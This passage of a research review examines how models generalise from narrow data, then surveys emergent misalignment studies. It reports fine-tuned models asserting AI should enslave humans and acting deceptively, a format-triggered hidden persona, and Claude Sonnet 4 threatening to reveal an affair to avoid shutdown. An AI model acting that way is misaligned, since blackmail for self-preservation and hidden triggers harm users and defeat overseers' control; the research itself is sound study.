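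Liu and colleagues' fix depends on a simplified dataset in which all stars have the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the masses range from 0.5 to 5 times that of the sun. When the mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to determine the next one, so a context of two could not work there. The high R² shows that the force is present in the network's internal state, but not that the network uses it or that the model would do better on unfamiliar kinds of motion, as Liu and colleagues speculate.

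Broad training data alone did not solve the problem either. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five solar systems and the true force at about 2% of those positions, then asked them to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, although their training data included a great deal of physics. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have learned the law but failed to connect it to the task.

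The data were therefore consistent with several rules, and the encoding and context length helped determine which one the model learned. Neither team directly tested how much the narrow data mattered. Such a test would keep the design fixed and add motions that ellipses cannot describe, such as those of three heavy bodies pulling on one another.

### How much variety produces a general rule

Varied data can favour a general rule even if a shortcut fits every example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved this for a small transformer and a copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Each sequence contains a trigger symbol twice, and the model has to repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler symbols before the first trigger always equals the number between the symbol to be copied and the second trigger. The model can therefore either look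 for the trigger or copy the symbol at the halfway point. Both methods are always right in training, but only looking for the trigger works when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

What matters is how much ℓ varies from one sequence to another. If qₗ is the share of sequences with filler length ℓ, the measure is

max-sum ratio = (largest value of qₗ/ℓ) / (sum of all values of qₗ/ℓ)

The ratio is 1 if the length ℓ is always 3, and 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. The transformer learns to look for the trigger if the ratio is below a threshold, and learns the shortcut if it is above a somewhat higher one. Both thresholds are roughly inversely proportional to the number of different triggers. Varying the length favors looking for the trigger because every sequence strengthens the connection between a trigger and the symbol after it, whereas the shortcut relies on connections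 between positions, and each length strengthens a different one.

Shifting the range to longer lengths also lowers the ratio. Lengths from 10 to 15 give 0.20, although that range is no wider than 3 to 8. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each set of weights. Kawata and colleagues found a similar but less sharp change in a three-layer transformer trained in the usual way.

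*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looks for a threshold in a different kind of task. A transformer sees examples of a rule that multiplies ten numbers by ten fixed weights and adds the results, and it has to apply the rule to new numbers. Each set of weights corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. In training, all the directions lay within some angle of a fixed direction. When this angle was below about 120°, the transformer did well only on directions like those in training. Above that, it did about equally well on all directions, even those opposite the fixed one. With noise in the examples, the threshold was about 135°.

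In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a training range of 120° out of a possible 180° contains about 94% of all directions, rather than two thirds, and a range of 135° contains more than 99%. The transformer generalised to directions as much as 60° away from any in its training, but only after training on a range that covered nearly all directions. Goddard and colleagues also found that with too few training tasks, the transformer memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the training range. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some theory for results of this kind, with a proof that a transformer trained on diverse tasks can solve a task that had no chance of appearing in training.

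Data from many sources may be no use if the sources do not differ in the spurious cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures this difference with a number, γ. When γ is 0, even unlimited data may not identify the intended rule. When γ is above 0, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ² under the paper's assumptions, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. In CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end of the level, γ for the coin's position is 0 even across a hundred thousand levels that differ in many other ways.

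Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where making the cue completely uninformative in the training data was the worst choice. They trained transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it matched the answer in a fixed share of the training examples. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs in which the model, at some point in training, correctly classified every test example where the cue was wrong.

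| Training examples where the cue matches (%) | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 0 |
| 70 | 7 | 43 |
| 90 | 0 | 77 |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger model soon learns the cue and confidently answers the examples that match it. Those examples then have little further effect on the weights, so the remaining 10% dominate training and push the model towards the true rule. They describe their evidence as correlational. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

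This experiment concerns the best proportion of counterexamples in data that already contain some. It does not support using narrow data, because even at 90%, one example in ten contradicts the cue. The contrast between CoinRun and the cheese maze suggests that the amount of variety needed also depends on the task.

### The criteria applied to the orbit model

The orbit model is highly reliable at predicting orbits, and someone who wants only that has no reason to reject it. It fails when someone uses it to find forces. The table shows how it would rate on each criterion.

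| Criterion | Verdict from ordinary orbits | What could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | Pass, with R² above 0.9999 | A sample of true forces |
| Universality across distributions | Pass, if each source is a different set of solar systems | Correct answers for a source that includes forces or other kinds of motion |
| Stability | Pass, if retrained models predict orbits equally well | Retrained models' answers to questions about force |
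| Agreement between models | Pass, since accurate models must nearly agree on positions | The same questions, put to models of different designs |
| Consistency of the computation | Pass, if the model handles all orbits in the same way | A hypothesis about what the model should compute, such as the force |

The criteria of past success and universality would expose the fault most directly, but applying them requires a few correct answers of a kind that the training data lack. Comparing the model's predictions with ten true forces would be enough to show that predictions like those in the table of formulas are far off.

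Testing stability and agreement requires less information, because a tester can find disagreements without knowing the correct answers. For example, a tester could fine-tune several models on the same few forces and compare their predictions for other systems. But agreement doesn't guarantee reliability, because models can share a shortcut, as all five kinds of network did in Othello.

Consistency of the computation is the hardest criterion to use here. A model that fits an ellipse to every orbit is consistent. To find the fault inside it, a researcher has to know to look for force, and both teams knew Newton's law in advance. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their probe, which can only compare a model with an account of the world that the tester supplies.

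Armstrong and colleagues show that very little extra information can be enough when someone recognises the right answer. Their company's method, whose details are unpublished, collected images without reward information from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one image for each goal and chose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals got it in 65.4%. Anyone who has seen the game can make that choice, but choosing between two candidate laws for an unfamiliar physical system would require a measurement for which the laws predict different results.

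## Broad models fine-tuned on narrow data

Unlike a transformer trained only on orbits, a large language model has already learned a great many rules by the time anyone fine-tunes it on a narrow dataset. It can write secure or faulty code, give sound or dangerous advice, and write like a modern expert or a Victorian one. A few hundred examples can change which of these it does by default. The change sometimes spreads far beyond the subject of the examples and sometimes fails to reach cases that seem closely related.

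### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security holes. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" to mean acting against human values.

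When the requests in the training examples gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the model generalised from what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions, and not just from the code.

In the usual test, a fine-tuned model answers a few open-ended questions, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) introduced new training datasets. Models fine-tuned on them gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and misalignment appeared in three model families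 and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. After a Qwen model with 14 billion weights was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, and about 60% of its answers to medical questions contained bad advice.

### Old names for birds

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 harmless examples in which the user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes through this data, the model behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US has 38 states.

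Similar training on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia made a model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

These models mostly learned a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. The bird model's disposition to answer as if it were the 1880s works much like a reasoning heuristic, because it produces answers that can be right or wrong. It gives the right boiling point of water but the wrong number of U.S. states, so its reliability can be measured on any specified class of questions.

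Hostility fits the definition less well, because a remark such as "I am bored" has no right answer. We can speak of reliability here only if we count an answer as right when it is what the developers intended. But the way a model generalises from bad medical advice does resemble choosing a heuristic. The training examples fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical". The unconditional rule is simpler and agrees with the conditional one on every training example, just as going right coincided with getting the coin in CoinRun.

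### Why the bird names spread

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. For two rules A and B that a model might follow,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last two factors are how much better A fits the new data and how strongly the model's earlier training favours A over B.

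Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic name one time in ten. The chance of 208 in a row is then 10⁻²⁰⁸, so the data overwhelmingly favour a rule that always gives 19th-century answers. But a rule that gives 19th-century answers only about birds fits the data equally well, so the fit factor between the two rules is 1. If earlier training made the general rule 20 times as likely as the birds-only rule, it is still 20 times as likely after 208 or even 208,000 such examples.

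Earlier training plausibly favours the general rule, because GPT-4.1 has processed many texts by 19th-century writers and probably none by anyone who writes like them only when naming birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this explanation speculative and have no theory that predicts how a model will generalise from a new dataset. A neural network also approximates Bayes' rule only roughly, at best.

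An experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that earlier training can determine how a model generalizes from narrow data. Researchers trained models on different written specifications of values, then fine-tuned them on identical data about cheese preferences. On unfamiliar subjects such as art and transport, each model expressed the values in its own specification, which could not have been predicted from the cheese data alone.

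### Forcing a model to stay narrow

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training on bad medical advice leads a model to learn the general rule. For comparison, they needed a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, which was hard to produce.

They began by mixing in good advice on other subjects. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all the bad medical advice. They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

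total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next word differ from the original model's. Suppose the original gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be 0. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

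| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60 | about 40 |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice on other subjects | under 5 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice, with the KL penalty | up to 65 | 0 |

So the model was able to learn the narrow rule. With a smaller λ, some models also gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general rule too weakly for it to show in their answers.

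### Efficiency and stability of the weights

The researchers then compared narrow and general solutions, using three kinds of small add-on to a single layer of the network. Training changes only the add-on. Its size is measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For example, the numbers 3 and 4 give a norm of 5.

They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low training loss with a small norm. To test this, they multiplied each finished add-on by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice at each resulting norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss. Even when each solution was scaled to minimize its loss, the general one had the lower loss.

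To measure stability, they disturbed the add-on x with random noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets its strength. With ε = 0.6, x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The noise then changes the direction of the add-on but not its size. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution with all three kinds of add-on. This adds another kind of stability to those described earlier, in which the training loss should stay about the same when the weights change.

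Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

A generally misaligned model fits medical examples better than one trained to misbehave only on medical questions. The researchers suggest, but have not yet tested, that this is because the narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical, and a question about jaw pain, for example, might be dental. The training loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a few very low probabilities can greatly raise the average loss. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is 0.105. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 97 questions out of 100, but 0.01 on the three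 it does not recognise as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.92, but so is its average loss, at 0.188.

Part of the difference in loss is expected, since a model trained to meet an additional requirement usually does somewhat worse on the original one. The return to the general solution is stronger evidence. If the two solutions had the same training loss, removing the penalty would not have pushed the model from one to the other.

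Soligo and colleagues acknowledged in a November 2025 talk that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise. They also found that, relative to its norm, the general solution affects the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one does. They suspect that pretraining makes general misalignment an easy concept for the model to use, but they ran no pretraining experiments to check this.

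### What training favours and what is correct

Efficiency and stability help explain which rule a model learns, but they are not evidence that the rule is right. Both measures use the loss on the training examples, where the two rules give the same answers, so neither measure provides information about cases where the rules disagree.

Whether the simpler rule is better depends on what the developers want. Someone who fine-tunes a model on good medical advice may hope it will become more careful on every subject, in which case it helps if the general solution is the efficient one. The same tendency to generalise does harm when the medical advice is bad. The bird data would have suited a developer who wanted the model to play a Victorian character, but not one who wanted to teach it the history of bird names.

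Agreement between models is no better as a sign of correctness here. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and advice on extreme sports all represent misalignment in nearly the same way. In each case, a single direction in the network's internal state separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Removing the direction found in one model also made models trained on the other datasets behave normally again. The models therefore agree closely on unwanted behaviour. They started from the same pretrained model, so the shared direction may come from that model.

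### How solid the effect is

A model with emergent misalignment can appear more or less misaligned depending on what the tester asks. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mostly used Qwen models with 32 billion weights and scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). In one comparison, the average score ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

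They also looked for a less harmful solution by varying how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, changed during training. A run might have reached such a solution if it had a lower training loss than another run and still gave harmless answers more often. The table shows the largest such advantage for two sets of questions.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Largest advantage (points out of 100) |
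|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harmful subjects | 24 | 15.7 |
| Questions about harmful subjects | 320 | 2.1 |

A tester using 24 questions, the size of the original set, could easily have concluded that one run had found a much safer solution, but the advantage nearly vanished with more questions. This fits the finding that training tends towards the general solution, but it also means small differences between models on the original questions deserve little weight.

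Zhang and colleagues' data also raise the possibility that deliberate harm is not the only cause of misalignment. They fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Any narrow fine-tuning may partly erase a model's earlier safety training, in which case some of the misalignment comes from forgetting rather than from a newly learned rule.

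Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on findings about reversing the effect. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

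Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, and they say that their results do not show it to be absent. The length problem concerns the cure. Their other negative result concerns earlier work, which had reported that the direction of the weight changes turns suddenly when a model becomes misaligned. They found such turns at various times, but the turns did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. They used only one base model and mainly one dataset, so other models might show a clearer pattern.

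Testing a model with a different prompt from the one used in training can also give misleading results. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the conversation. When researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on insecure code with its default system prompt and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant", it showed much less misalignment than when the two prompts matched. The bad behaviour depended partly on the training prompt, and a tester who overlooked this might conclude that the training had been harmless. The same problem affects a popular remedy, in which developers add an instruction to misbehave during training and remove it afterwards. Some of the apparent benefit comes from the change of prompt, though it is unclear how much.

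Betley, Cocola and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this by fine-tuning a model on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in a distinctive format. The other 97% of the data was ordinary, well-behaved answers. The model took on Hitler's persona when the format appeared and behaved normally otherwise, so a test without the format would have missed the problem.

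Models made for these experiments may also differ from those that developers train for wider use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal states of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on unrelated web text. The differences in the first five tokens alone often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, such as cake baking or risky investments. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes these traces. Since most developers use far more varied data, results from narrowly trained models may not apply to their models.

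### Alignment training that stays narrow

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that a little training on good behaviour may improve only the behaviour trained, though developers often hope it will improve a model everywhere. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, including one where it could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an affair. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after further training on different data, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

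| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with the model also discussing its reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | 3 | about 1 |

Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, which cover many other situations. Training on the advice data improved both results, although giving advice in a chat looks much less like the test. A developer with only the test scores would have rated the last two rows of the table as equally good.

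The advice data worked partly because the situations were different and partly because Claude had rewritten the answers to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, training on the advice data left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right often teaches more than showing the action alone, though they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

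Their explanation of the original failure resembles the one for the bird names. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. They suggest that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about admirable AI systems reduced misbehaviour even though the stories were not about these dilemmas.

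The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But some targeted training does generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models.

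Training on bad medical advice generalises more easily than training on good behaviour in dilemmas, possibly because it requires the model to change more. A normal assistant almost never gives harmful medical advice, so it is very unlikely to produce the training examples unless its general character changes. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the dilemmas, and a small adjustment for one recognisable type of story could fix many of the rest. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

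### What could have predicted these results

Before fine-tuning, a developer has no finished model to test and so cannot apply most of the criteria directly. The original model's past success is a poor guide to how the fine-tuned model will behave, because fine-tuning changes the rules that produced that success. Success on new examples of the training task is not much better as a guide, because the bird model would have done perfectly on further requests for birds.

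Researchers could have used agreement between models to predict emergent misalignment in later models, since the effect had already appeared in several families. They could not have predicted the first case this way, and experts failed to foresee it in a survey registered before the results were known. Similarly, the German city names would have been a useful warning about the bird names only to someone who saw that the two datasets were alike.

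Comparing the efficiency of candidate rules might help predict which one a model will learn from a new dataset. A developer could train a small model to follow each rule and check which one reaches a lower loss with a smaller weight change. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest applying such tests to their own experiments. But the developer has to think of the candidates first, and few people would have predicted that training on a list of birds could make a model behave as if it were the 19th century.

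Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal states on the test questions to predict how harmless its answers would be after fine-tuning. Their predictor explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions, but fitting it required scores from a model that had already been fine-tuned. They also found that when a test question's internal representation overlaps more with those of the training questions, fine-tuning tends to shift the test and training representations in more similar ways. This overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer.

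Repeating a fine-tuning run with different random seeds can expose uncertainty that the training loss does not reveal. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models to act as particular US presidents in response to strings of digits that contained the president's number, then tested them on presidents left out of the training data. The models learned the pattern with some seeds but not others. In the successful runs, accuracy rose from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss.

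For the other results, the most useful check is universality across distributions, applied after fine-tuning and before release. One question about the number of US states would have exposed the bird model, and a few questions unrelated to medicine would expose most models trained on bad medical advice. For Claude, the separate audits could serve as this check because the developers had not trained the model on them. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.
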